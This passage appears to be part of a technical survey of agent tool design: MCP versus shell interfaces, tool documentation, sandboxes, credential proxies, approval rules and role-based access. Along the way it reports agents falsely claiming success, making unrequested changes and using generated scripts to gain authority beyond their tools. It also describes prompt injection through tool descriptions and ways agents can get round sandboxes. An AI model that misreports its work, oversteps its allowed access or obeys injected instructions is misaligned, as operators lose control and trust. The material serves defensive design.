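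Alier Forment and colleagues also report that token use varied 139-fold between harnesses for one 27-billion-parameter model. That figure overstates the harness's effect because it compares Tau on the command line with Codex using MCP. The MCP-to-command-line ratio of 29 also comes from that Codex run. Among the model's completed command-line runs, token use varied about 18-fold.

Three of 19 runs failed with each interface. The failed runs cost a total of $0.41 with MCP and $0.06 with the command line, or 12.9% and 2.2% of the spending on each. This is weak evidence against MCP because the amounts are small and the MCP failures happened to involve more expensive configurations. The MCP percentage was above 40% until the researchers found that they had given one server a credential's name instead of its value. After they corrected the credential, the agent completed the task in all three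 repeat runs.

These comparisons depend on knowing which runs succeeded. The agent's own report isn't enough, because an agent that wrongly reports success writes the same closing message as one that succeeded. After each run, a program therefore checked GitHub for the branch, the patched file and the pull request, and compared the reported file count with the true one. In one repeat run, Tau opened a pull request, gave the right count and exited without an error, but never created the required branch or applied the patch.

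The experimenters also had to check which interface the agent had used. In an earlier experiment, agents had an MCP server but could also reach GitHub in other ways, and they used only the MCP tools in just 6 of 21 runs. Naming the interface in the prompt made little difference. Removing the GitHub login from the shell worked better, though a few agents still ran some shell commands alongside the MCP tools.

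### Unforeseen tasks and unforeseen actions

A general interface can handle unforeseen tasks because it doesn't limit the agent to actions chosen in advance, but this also makes harmful actions possible. For example, the `api_call` tool that orders an iPad can also delete the product catalogue if the login permits it. Mak and colleagues' unrestricted shell has the same drawback, although it scored well above a fixed set of tools.

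In ServiceNow's study, the terminal agents' extra freedom did little visible harm. On tasks that only required finding information, they tried to change something in 9 of 465 attempts, compared with 2 of 466 for agents with MCP catalogues. In one GitLab task, the agents had to find the access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace it. But nobody was attacking these agents, and each unwanted change affected only one record. The same mistake could do more damage in a company where one change sets off others.

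Models don't reliably choose the narrowest option that would do the job. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models requests about email, online shopping or files and had them pick one of 20 skills for each. Several skills could usually handle a request, but some allowed much more than it needed. Depending on the model, 36% to 53% of answers were too broad or missing.

In a second test, each model received the full text of one skill, including its limits, and chose from all the tools for that field. Choosing even one tool outside the reference answer counted as a failure, and by this strict standard the models failed 45% to 67% of the time. The prompts never asked for the least privilege, and the models only named tools without running them. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a skill's written limits to restrict an agent that has broader tools available.

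Removing the broader tools works better, but only if every remaining tool is as narrow as it looks. On 12 tasks in ServiceNow's study, the agent with the MCP catalogue had no tool for the data it needed, so it used another tool to create a script on the ServiceNow platform. The script ran with all the privileges of the agent's login, which gave the agent much more authority than someone reading its list of tools would expect. An auditor would also have had to read the script, rather than a simple record of each request, to understand what the agent did.

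### What a narrow catalogue offers

Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, argue for narrow tools. Suppose a support agent only needs to look up orders and add notes to them. If `get_order` and `add_note` are separate tools, an operator can let everyone use the first but only some staff use the second. The server keeps the login, so the agent can't copy it into a message.

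Each call can also leave a readable log entry, such as "Maria's agent called `add_note` on order 5512 at 14:02". A shell's log entry might be `python fix.py`, which doesn't show what the agent did unless somebody also kept the file. A typed result has named fields, whereas the text a command prints can change between operating systems or versions, so a program that counts lines of output will give the wrong answer if an update adds a header.

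These are real advantages, but Malik and colleagues overstate the contrast. They argue from worked examples rather than an experiment, and they compare an unrestricted shell with a properly configured MCP server. In their database example, the shell agent logs in as an administrator, while the MCP agent gets a tool that can only read. A read-only database account would also stop the shell agent from deleting data. They also list human approval as impossible with a command line, although Claude Code can ask the user before it runs a command.

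Bechard and colleagues accept that typed tools make permissions and auditing easier, but they would limit the agent mainly by restricting the account it logs in with. Blocking individual shell commands achieves little. In the ServiceNow runs they analysed, 97% of the terminal agent's calls used `curl`, a program that sends web requests and can reach the whole API. If an operator blocks `curl`, the agent can write a short script that does the same thing. A read-only account limits anything the agent tries on that platform, including both of these methods. Bechard and colleagues didn't test such accounts against attacks, and their own harness let the agent read its login credentials.

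Account permissions are often too coarse to set every limit an operator wants. A service may let an operator choose whether an account can edit orders, but offer no way to allow notes while blocking price changes. The code behind an `add_note` tool can enforce that limit, provided the agent has no other way to edit orders.

The right scope for the interface depends mainly on how well the designer can list the tasks in advance. If an agent does the same few jobs every day, a handful of tools can cover them, and there's little reason to give it a shell. For open-ended work, a general tool with a restricted account is usually more practical than predicting every operation. The ServiceNow server had the weaknesses of both approaches, because its 83 tools couldn't handle most of the tasks, yet one of them let the agent run arbitrary code.

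When an agent with a narrow catalogue fails, a developer can tell from the log whether it lacked a tool, lacked a field or misused the tools it had. Adding a missing field often requires only a small change to one tool definition and the code behind it. Replacing the catalogue with a shell would also solve the problem, but would give the agent far more authority than the task required.

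## Deciding how much the agent should know about how a tool works

An agent can have every tool and permission a task requires and still fail because it doesn't know how a tool behaves. *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) gives an example from a commercial search service with filters for job seniority and company size. A request for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 results with the filters written as `vp` and `51,200`. Changing `vp` to `vice_president` returned none. Writing the range as `51-200` returned 160,884, the same number as leaving out the size filter, so the server had apparently ignored the range. The service reported success every time. An agent that knew the filters' names but not their formats couldn't tell which result was correct.

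### Six levels of knowledge

| Level | What an agent might know about `create_pull_request` |
|---|---|
| Name | The tool opens pull requests |
| Argument schema | It needs a repository, a branch and a title |
| Description of behaviour | It emails the reviewers and starts the automated tests |
| Written procedure | This team runs its own tests before calling it |
| Source code | After a timeout, it sends the request to GitHub again |
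| Experience of results | Calls fail when the branch has no new commits |

The levels are roughly in order of detail, but an agent can skip some of them. It can gain experience with a tool that has no description, and it can follow a procedure that specifies when to use a tool without explaining how the tool works.

A tool server normally gives the agent only the first three levels. Even if the developers have published the code, the server may be running a different version. An agent that calls another agent through Agent2Agent knows even less.

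A command-line program can offer almost every level. The agent can read the help text and often the source, and it can try the command on a test file. If the program is well known, the agent has also learned about it in training. With a code-execution interface, the agent can read the functions it calls, but these are only stubs, so their code doesn't show what the server does. The agent can still experiment without reading much output, since a program can call a tool and print only the first row of the result.

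A skill adds a written procedure and often the source of some scripts. If the agent runs a script without reading it, as with Anthropic's PDF skill, the agent knows only the script's description in SKILL.md.

Agents often don't use information that is available to them. In *CodeCompass* (2026), coding agents had a tool that mapped how the parts of a codebase depend on each other, and an instruction to call it before editing any file. In 51 of 88 runs, they never called it. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) reports 3,033 interactions with documentation files across 557 real coding sessions. About 60% involved instruction files for agents or the agents' own working notes, and only 1.3% involved API references. Only 7.5% followed a failure. These counts exclude websites and the models' existing knowledge, so the agents may have got the information from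 those sources. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that an agent will look up a crucial detail. It is safer to put the detail in the tool's definition, which the model receives before it writes the call.

### What tool descriptions leave out

Many definitions lack such details. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers on six components, including purpose, limitations and parameters. The model found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. This standard is strict because a weakness in any component counts, but 56% of the descriptions didn't even state the tool's purpose clearly.

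They give the example of a stock-price tool whose description mentions "start and end" without naming the arguments or giving a date format. A model that can't work out how to request specific dates requests a broad period instead, and receives years of prices when the user asked about one month. Naming the arguments `start_date` and `end_date` and stating the format solves the problem.

When Hasan and colleagues had a model fill in all six components of the tool descriptions, agents' success rates rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but they also took 67% more steps, and performance fell in about one case in six. Shorter descriptions that kept only some of the components often worked equally well, and removing the examples made no clear difference.

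Better descriptions may help weaker models more. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to rewrite tool descriptions. With the rewritten descriptions, GPT-4.1's success rate on multi-step queries rose from 33.5% to 44.6%. Gemini-3-pro-preview gained at most 1.4 points, but on a different benchmark, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. In one example, a tool looks up the year a scientific work was published. When asked about Newton's law of gravitation, an agent entered the name of the law. With a description that asked for the work's full title, it entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* instead.

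For a new tool, the rewriting model is given only the existing definition and never runs the tool. It can infer that a latitude must lie between -90 and 90, but it can't discover that the tool also sends an email if the definition doesn't mention it. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared tool descriptions with the code behind them and found that 775 of 2,214 servers (35%) had at least one tool whose description didn't match its code. Undeclared side effects made up about a quarter of the mismatches. Someone has to read the code or watch what the tool does to correct these descriptions.

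### Learning a tool by using it

*OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can work out for themselves what a tool's definition leaves out. It distinguishes two kinds of opacity. Documentation opacity occurs when a tool's behaviour is regular enough to describe, but the documentation is missing or wrong. Intrinsic opacity occurs when the behaviour is too complex to describe fully. For example, even a search engine's creators can't predict how it will rank every result.

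The benchmark has three environments. BFCL-Opaque consists of simple function calls, with the functions renamed `function_1`, `function_2` and so on, and some or all of their documentation removed. In the chess environment, the agent chooses for each move among chess engines that look identical but differ in strength or in the phase of the game they play well. In BrowseComp Domains, the agent answers difficult research questions with nine or ten search tools, most of which cover only one part of a document collection.

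Hallinan and colleagues also propose ToolObserver, which revises tool documentation using the results of an agent's calls. The agent attempts a task with whatever descriptions it has, and the system records its calls and their results. A second model, the editor, reads the record and revises the descriptions. The agent then tries again with the revised versions.

In the chess and research environments, where all tasks share the same tools, the agent practises on a training set first. The editor drafts descriptions from batches of ten records and merges the drafts, keeping patterns that recur across batches. The editor also sees the correct answers or a score for the chess position, which is feedback a company may not have for its own tasks. In BFCL-Opaque, each task has its own tools, so the agent practises on the task itself without seeing the answer.

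On the function calls, agents that had accurate descriptions but no argument names called the functions without any arguments and completed none of the tasks. ToolObserver raised the completion rate to 86%, compared with 95% for the full original documentation. Without descriptions or argument names, GPT-5 completed 80% of the tasks with ToolObserver and 44% with Play2Prompt, an older method that tests each tool separately before the task begins. Play2Prompt used about 1.7 million tokens on this testing, 7.5 times as many as ToolObserver. In the easier settings, the ratio fell to as little as 3.5.

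Gains were smaller in the other two environments, as these results for GPT-5 show. The chess figures are the share of turns on which the agent chose the best engine, and the research figures are the share of correct answers.

| Environment | Initial descriptions | Learned descriptions | Accurate descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines for different phases | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Chess engines of different strength | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
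| Specialised search tools | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| Specialised tools and a general one | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

Some of the learned descriptions were wrong. One engine played well in openings and made random moves in all other phases, but the editor recommended it mainly for endgames. Even after learning, GPT-5 chose the best of the three engines no more often than random choice would, which is a third of the time. Its Elo rating (a standard measure of chess strength) still rose from 1,572 to 1,756, but it reached 2,341 with accurate descriptions.

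A developer who knows how a tool behaves should therefore document that behavior instead of leaving the agent to discover it. If nobody knows, it makes more sense for the agent to learn from results, provided that someone checks the new descriptions before other agents rely on them.

### Reading the source code

Source code could give an agent details that neither a description nor a few trial calls would reveal. Security testing offers some indirect evidence. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested how well six AI systems could find 132 vulnerabilities in the business logic of real applications, with and without source code. Together, the systems found 58 at least once with the source and 41 without it. Every system did better with the source, but the largest improvement was six times the smallest.

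This suggests that models can learn how software behaves from its code, but that some benefit much more than others. It doesn't show that an agent would use a tool better after reading its source, because the task was to find flaws. Source access may help most with a short script that can delete or send something. For a large program, reading the relevant code could easily take more effort than the task is worth.

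### Whether familiar commands are easier to use

People who prefer the command line often argue that models know it better. Training data contains decades of shell scripts, manuals and forum answers, but it may not include a company's new MCP tool at all. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) argues more generally that developers can define any tool they like, so most tools are unlike anything the model saw in training, and even strong models often get the format of a call wrong. Varda and Pai made a similar case for letting agents write TypeScript.

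The argument is plausible, but these sources contain no measurements that support it. In the ServiceNow study, agents needed few notes about GitLab's well-known API, which fits the argument but doesn't test it. A direct test would give agents the same program with either its usual command names or invented ones, and equally good help text for both. Familiarity also has a drawback, because a model may have learned an option that a later version of the program has removed.

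### The same actions as tool calls and as commands

*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) tests whether the form of an interface matters when an agent can do the same things through it. Their method, MICA, generates two interfaces from one list of operations and arguments. One has named tools that take JSON, as in MCP, and the other takes commands such as `bench webshop search --query 'blue shirt'`. The same software checks and carries out the actions in both cases. Because Shi and colleagues invented the commands, the experiment tests the command-line form separately from any familiarity the agent has with real shell programs.

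Six models attempted 134 tasks in ALFWorld (a simulated household described in text), 100 in WebShop (an online shop) and 100 in ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). The table shows scores out of 100 for three of the models.

| Model | ALFWorld, CLI / MCP | WebShop, CLI / MCP | ScienceWorld, CLI / MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |
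| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |

Neither interface was better overall. Qwen3-14B did far worse with MCP in the household but somewhat better with it in the shop. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model overall, the gap was under 4 points in every environment. The largest, in ALFWorld, was five tasks out of 134. Differences would probably be small for current frontier models too, although the experiment didn't include any.

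Shi and colleagues also compared each pair of runs step by step. In 94.3% of the 2,004 pairs, the two runs differed at some point, usually near the beginning, in the action chosen, the result, or how the agent handled a failure. Some of these differences may do no harm, since even searching the shop for slightly different words counts as one.

Some differences between the interfaces did affect the outcome. In one WebShop task, the agent had to search for men's shirts. On the command line, it put the search text in single quotation marks, and the apostrophe in "men's" ended the quotation early, so the command failed. The agent corrected the command but ran out of steps before finishing the task. With MCP, the apostrophe caused no trouble and the agent bought a suitable shirt.

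Their repair method, DART, handles errors of this kind. After a failed call, the model first writes the operation and arguments in a neutral form, and the harness checks that the action is valid. The model then rewrites the action in the format the interface requires. If the format is still wrong, the model gets one chance to correct it without changing the action, whereas an ordinary retry would let it abandon a good action over a formatting error such as a misplaced quotation mark.

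DART was tested only with Gemini-2.5-Flash, where scores rose by 4.4 to 9.0 points with MCP and by 0.8 to 6.7 points with the command line. Token use per task fell by 4,300 to 27,100 with MCP but changed little or rose with the command line. The agent nearly always wrote the action correctly once it had stated it separately. The final correction was needed only four times and worked in three of them, so there's little evidence about that step.

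### The same job with six tool designs

A larger experiment used a real shell. In *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), Xu, Saghir and colleagues, mostly from Microsoft and Purdue University, gave coding agents six sets of tools with similar capabilities:

- a shell alone
- a shell with simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files
- a shell with a search tool that accepts plain-language questions
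- a shell with a tool for recording hypotheses
- a shell with a scratchpad for notes
- Python alone

Three models attempted each of 65 software bugs ten times with each design, for a total of 11,700 runs. Each model solved a similar share of the bugs whichever design it used. The designs differed more in consistency, exploration and cost.

The measure of consistency was pass^k, the probability that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent makes *n* attempts and *c* succeed, then

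```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, pass^5 is 56/252, or 0.22, even though the agent succeeds 80% of the time.

Averaging pass^5 over tasks can separate agents with the same overall success rate. Suppose one agent solves the first of two bugs on all ten attempts and never solves the second, while another solves each bug on five of ten attempts. Both succeed half the time, but the average pass^5 is 0.5 for the first agent and 1/252, or about 0.004, for the second. A user can rely on the first agent to fix the first bug, but can't rely on the second agent to fix either.

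Xu and colleagues found these values of pass^9:

| Design | Qwen3Coder-30B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell alone | 0.020 | 0.266 | 0.252 |
| With simple file tools | 0.094 | 0.280 | 0.283 |
| With plain-language search | 0.032 | 0.235 | 0.295 |
| With hypothesis tracker | 0.031 | 0.265 | 0.271 |
| With scratchpad | 0.017 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| Python alone | 0.002 | 0.249 | 0.252 |

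Only the simple file tools improved consistency for all three models. The gain was largest for Qwen, the weakest model, and held up when the researchers tripled the number of attempts for Qwen and Kimi. The shell could do everything the file tools did, but the file tools were harder to misuse. Qwen's broken edits fell from 1.64 to 0.19 per run and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. But calls aimed at the wrong file or folder rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the tools reported mistakes that a shell command would have let pass.

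Qwen was familiar with the shell but evidently still made about one syntax error per run. The stronger models made few errors of any kind, so the file tools helped them less. The tools also raised these models' costs, because an action that fitted in one shell command now took several calls. Python, by contrast, let agents combine many operations, which cut steps by 41.6% and token use by 56.3% compared with the shell alone.

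With plain-language search, agents opened over 11% more of the files likely to be relevant, but they also opened more irrelevant ones. Their final fixes were hardly more varied. The hypothesis tracker and scratchpad made little difference because the agents mostly used them to write down what they would have thought anyway.

### What the knowledge is good for

Knowing more about a tool could help an agent recover from errors, foresee side effects and notice wrong results. The evidence is best for recovery. Agents in BFCL-Opaque went from completing no tasks to completing 86% of them by learning from failed calls. Shi and colleagues found that the form of the interface also affects recovery. After a failed action in WebShop, Qwen3-4B's next attempt was valid 77% of the time with MCP and 50% with the command line. It went on to complete the task in only 34% of cases with MCP and 18% with the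 command line, because a valid call can still be a poor choice.

The case for foresight rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. If an agent knows that `create_pull_request` starts a paid build, it has a reason to wait until the branch is ready. The survey of mismatched descriptions shows how often this information is missing, but not whether agents would act on it. Zhang and colleagues' agent recognised the danger of microwaving a phone and did it anyway, which is a reason to doubt that they would.

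*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured how well agents notice wrong results by introducing faults into tools in 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong, so their ability to spot a false value is weaker than 58.8% suggests. Asking them to check each result didn't close the gap between reported errors and plausible wrong values.

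Even an agent that notices a wrong value may not correct it. *RITE* (2026) put wrong values into the records of e-commerce agents' earlier steps. Agents often failed to suspect the value, those that did suspect it didn't reliably fetch it again, and those that fetched it again didn't always carry the correction through to the end. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), invented answers typically began when the agent accepted faulty data the first time it saw it, before retrying anything.

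These results favour having the harness check tool output over giving the agent more information and relying on it to notice faults. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes SilentGuard, a harness that checks every tool result and rechecks any that fails. When a quarter of results were faulty, it answered 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 25% without a guard. SilentGuard lowers the error rate by declining to answer when it can't verify a result, so the user has to find those answers another way.

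Somebody has to know the tool well enough to write such checks, but it doesn't have to be the agent. For the search service that ignored a badly written size range, a harness could run the query with and without the range. If both queries return 160,884 results, the service probably ignored the range.

### What the knowledge costs

Telling the agent more about a tool uses more of its context window, which is easy to measure. A longer description can also make the agent do more work, as shown by the 67% increase in steps that Hasan and colleagues found.

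Any text added for the agent also gives attackers a place to try to influence it. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that editing a tool's description can drastically increase how often models choose it, even if the tool itself stays the same. Help text, source comments and documentation can also contain hostile instructions. Hostile text is probably as much of a risk for descriptions that an agent learns from results as for skills it writes for itself, though Hallinan and colleagues didn't test this.

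The third drawback is that the agent may come to rely on details that change. If an agent learns from the source code that a tool happens to return the newest bug report first, it may build a procedure that depends on that order and breaks when the developers change it. Programmers have long handled this problem with information hiding, which means exposing what other programs may rely on and concealing the rest. Guo and colleagues apply the same principle to tool descriptions. The evidence of this problem in agents is mostly anecdotal, such as Ronacher's trouble with outdated instructions for the Sentry server.

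A good description therefore covers the behaviour that the developers intend to keep. For `create_pull_request`, it would state the format of each argument, what the tool returns, that a call emails the reviewers and starts a build, and whether the agent can safely repeat a call after a timeout. It could leave out which internal service sends the emails, since knowing that wouldn't change how the agent should use the tool.

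## Confining the processes that act for the agent

An agent that knows exactly what `create_pull_request` does can still call it at the wrong moment, or because a stranger put an instruction to do so in a bug report. Knowing how a tool works doesn't restrict what the agent can do with it, so software outside the model has to set the limits. Most of that software restricts processes, the running programs that act for the agent.

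### What a separate process gives

Each process has its own memory, so a tool server can keep a GitHub token from the agent. A process can also run under a separate account with its own files and credentials, and the operating system will then stop it from opening the user's. Unless somebody creates that account, a local MCP server runs under the user's account, and even a server whose only tool reports the weather can read the SSH keys that log the user in to other machines.

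According to Model Context Protocol's security policy, the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". A malicious server can run any code as soon as the harness starts it, and anyone who wants to limit its rights must do so separately. Running the server under the same account as the agent also exposes the server's secrets. On Linux, a program can normally read the environment variables of other programs under the same account, so an agent with an unrestricted shell may be able to find the server's token there.

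A skill's script runs wherever the agent's other shell commands run, under the same restrictions. This can make it safer than a tool server. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and any processes they start, but Anthropic notes that local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. With the sandbox on, a Python file would therefore be confined if it ran as a skill's script but not if it ran as a local server. A remote server can't open the user's files, and what it can do in the user's accounts depends on the tokens it holds.

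### Files, network and system calls

Coding agents differ in how much they restrict by default. The table shows these defaults on a user's own machine, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Working folder and a temporary folder | Workspace, including temporary folders |
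| Network access for sandboxed commands | Each new host needs approval | Off |
| Sandbox on native Windows | None | Yes |

File restrictions mainly prevent damage outside the project. They don't stop an agent from deleting the project's own code. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can also read almost every file on the machine, including credential files, unless the user lists those files as off limits.

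Some files inside the project need protection too. If an agent could edit the harness's settings or a git hook (a script that git runs automatically), it could plant a command that later runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code blocks writes to these files and to the skills folder, and Codex makes its own settings folder and `.git` read-only. These restrictions occasionally break commands, such as a `git merge` that has to replace a skill.

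A network allowlist stops a program from sending a stolen file to an attacker's machine. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each host name against the allowlist. But if the list includes github.com, the program can still upload the file to a public repository there. The proxy also relies on the host name the program gives and doesn't normally decrypt the traffic, so a program may be able to name an allowed host and reach a different one. Most database drivers and plain `ssh` ignore proxy settings, so they can't connect even to hosts on the list.

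The file and network limits depend on each other. An agent that can read an SSH key and reach any host can send the key away, and one that can write anywhere can change a startup file to gain network access later.

System-call filters work at a lower level. A system call is a request a program makes to the operating system's kernel, for example to open a file or a connection. On Linux, a filter called seccomp can reject chosen kinds of call. Codex uses it by default. In Claude Code it is an optional extra that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. A socket can connect a sandboxed program to one with far more authority. Access to Docker's socket, for example, effectively gives control of the whole machine. Lampson's transitivity rule applies here too, because a sandbox achieves little if the program inside can act through an unconfined one. However, a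 filter can't distinguish a useful call from a harmful one of the same kind.

When a tool doesn't work inside a sandbox, the usual remedy is to exempt it, which can undo much of the protection. On a Mac, `gh` may fail to verify secure connections inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic suggests excluding `gh` commands from the sandbox, and they then run with the user's full access and stored login. With that exclusion, the pull-request skill would run the team's tests inside the sandbox and open the pull request outside it.

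Claude can also ask to retry a failed command without the sandbox. A user's rule that approves `curl` commands also approves retrying them this way, with no prompt. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. An organisation that relies on the sandbox should change the settings that control these two behaviours, `allowUnsandboxedCommands` and `failIfUnavailable`.

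### Containers and virtual machines

The whole harness can also run inside a container or virtual machine. The limits then cover the harness's own file tools and local MCP servers, which Claude Code's shell sandbox does not. Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and gives the strongest separation. Anthropic also offers a lighter option, still in beta, that applies the shell sandbox's restrictions to any process, such as all of Claude Code or a single MCP server.

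None of these boundaries protects what the user puts inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login. Containers also take work to set up, since someone has to choose the folders, credentials and network rules for each one. A sandbox inside an unprivileged container may have to run in a weaker mode, because the container blocks some of the operations it needs.

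### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Blocking access to a GitHub token protects it, but then `gh` can't log in. Claude Code can mask the token instead. The sandboxed command receives a placeholder and includes it in its requests. The proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real token, but only in requests to hosts the user has chosen. A program that prints or saves its credentials reveals only the placeholder.

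If the user doesn't name the hosts for a token, the proxy sends the real value to every allowed host that receives the placeholder. The proxy also has to decrypt traffic to make the swap, which requires an experimental setting. For some services, such as Amazon's cloud service, a swap isn't enough because requests must carry a signature computed from the secret key. The proxy has to sign each of these requests again, which it can't do for streaming uploads.

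In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy holds the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and issues narrower credentials for use inside it. Codex's cloud version takes the simpler approach of providing secrets while a setup script installs the project's dependencies, then removing them before the agent starts. This prevents the agent from leaking the secrets, but also from using them for a task.

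A credential proxy prevents theft of the token but not its misuse. If an agent follows injected text, the proxy will still authenticate its requests, so the agent remains a confused deputy.

### Permission rules and human approval

Permission rules determine whether a tool call runs. They work well for MCP tools, because each call includes the tool's name, but are weaker for shell commands. Claude Code applies them to the text of the command, so a rule about `git push` won't match a script that runs `git push`. A sandbox still restricts that script while it runs.

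Permission rules also have to match the sandbox's settings. In Claude Code, a sandbox setting that stops shell commands from reading a file doesn't stop the built-in `Read` tool from reading it. A permission rule that denies reading the file blocks both, because Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox.

Codex always asks for approval before calling an MCP tool that its server labels as destructive. It's safe to act on this label even when it comes from an untrusted server, but a tool without the label may still be destructive.

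Human approval can catch mistakes that fixed rules allow, such as an email to the wrong customer. It depends on the person understanding the request, but a shell command may give only a script's name, not its contents. If the script is in the project folder, the agent may have edited it since the person last read it. Approvals can also stay in effect after the task that needed them. When a user approves a host in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, later sessions can reach it too.

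Frequent approval prompts take time, and people probably read them less carefully as they pile up. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* lists fewer prompts as one reason to use a sandbox, because the harness can run a command without asking when the operating system limits what the command can do. OpenAI makes a similar point about productivity and has added a second agent that reviews requests to leave the sandbox. This agent considers the user's intent and the likely harm, and if the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

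An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but it is a language model and can make mistakes or be misled. Anthropic describes its equivalent as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary. The reviewer in Codex sees only actions that already need approval, so anything the sandbox permits goes ahead without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who get too many requests to adjust the sandbox first, for example by making one more folder writable, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

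### A permission manifest for tool servers

Phone apps must declare the permissions they need, and the phone's software blocks the rest. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to local MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that describes the server's purpose and lists the permissions it needs from a fixed set of 18, such as reading files, running commands or using the camera.

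The manifest lists general permissions, which the user makes specific when the server starts. For example, a GitHub server's manifest might list network access and environment variables, and the user would then approve `api.github.com` and the variable that holds the token. AgentBound runs the server in a Docker container that contains only the approved folders and variables, with a firewall that blocks every address the user hasn't approved. The server's code doesn't need to change.

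The container downloads and installs the server's package before the firewall takes effect, so it seems that code run during installation could access the network without restriction.

Since existing servers have no manifests, Bühler and colleagues had language models write them for 296 popular servers. For each server, one model read the code and documentation and produced five drafts, which a second model merged. Of these servers, 83% needed outgoing network access and 74% needed to read files.

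They then sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers, most of whom never replied. They report that 80.9% were correct, based on about 21 verdicts, 17 of them favourable. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated versions agreed with theirs on 96.5% of the individual permissions, but this includes the many permissions that a server obviously doesn't need. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would make a server fail instead of giving it too much access.

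Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound against 14 attacks from two public collections. It stopped eight fully and one, which combined several methods, in part. In one case, a maps server secretly replaced Google's address with an attacker's, and the firewall blocked the connection. The other five attacks succeeded while staying within the permissions the servers already had. For instance, the description of a server that tells the time included an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through another server.

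The container added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup and less than a millisecond to each operation, so speed is no reason to avoid it. Deciding what to approve is the larger burden. In the experiments, a tester who understood the servers granted the permissions, and some manifests were written for the test. A user who approves access to the whole home folder to clear an error message would get much less protection.

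### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

AgentBound limits what a server can reach on the machine, but not which of the server's tools the agent may call. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) describe their company's product, Skilder, which does limit the tools an agent may call. Skilder is an MCP server that sits between the agent and an organization's other tools. It groups these tools into roles, such as Tier 1 Support or Billing Admin, each with its own skills and instructions.

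The agent starts with a list of roles and four general tools. It calls `learn` to open a role and receive that role's instructions and tool definitions. It then requests a tool through `call_tool`, and Skilder rejects the request if the tool doesn't belong to a role the agent has opened. A separate setting, fixed when the session starts, determines which roles the agent may open.

Hiding a tool and refusing calls to it are easy to confuse, but only refusal counts as confinement. Hiding a tool means leaving its definition out of the prompt, which makes the model less likely to call it by mistake. The model could still get the tool's name from its training or from hostile text, and the server might still carry out the call, whereas refusing a call works whatever the model writes.

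An experiment by Stettler and colleagues shows that refusing a tool call works without hiding the tool. In the experiment, a customer wanted a refund after an outage, and company policy required the agent to open a ticket and offer two alternatives first. The researchers tested six models with all the tools visible and with roles. In some runs, a guard refused any refund that came before the required steps.

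| Set-up | Refunds issued too early | Task completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All tools visible, no guard | 9 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All tools visible, with guard | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Roles, no guard | 5 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Roles, with guard | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The guard prevented early refunds in both set-ups. Roles made no clear difference to how many tasks the agents completed, and the gap between nine and five early refunds could be due to chance.

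Requiring the agent to open a role before using its tools does little to limit the agent, because it decides when to open one. If injected text leads a support agent to open the billing role, and the session allows that role, Skilder will accept billing calls from then on. The agent's authority therefore includes the tools of every role it may open. The log shows when the agent opened each role, which helps an investigator afterwards, but the firm limit is the list of allowed roles fixed at the start of the session.

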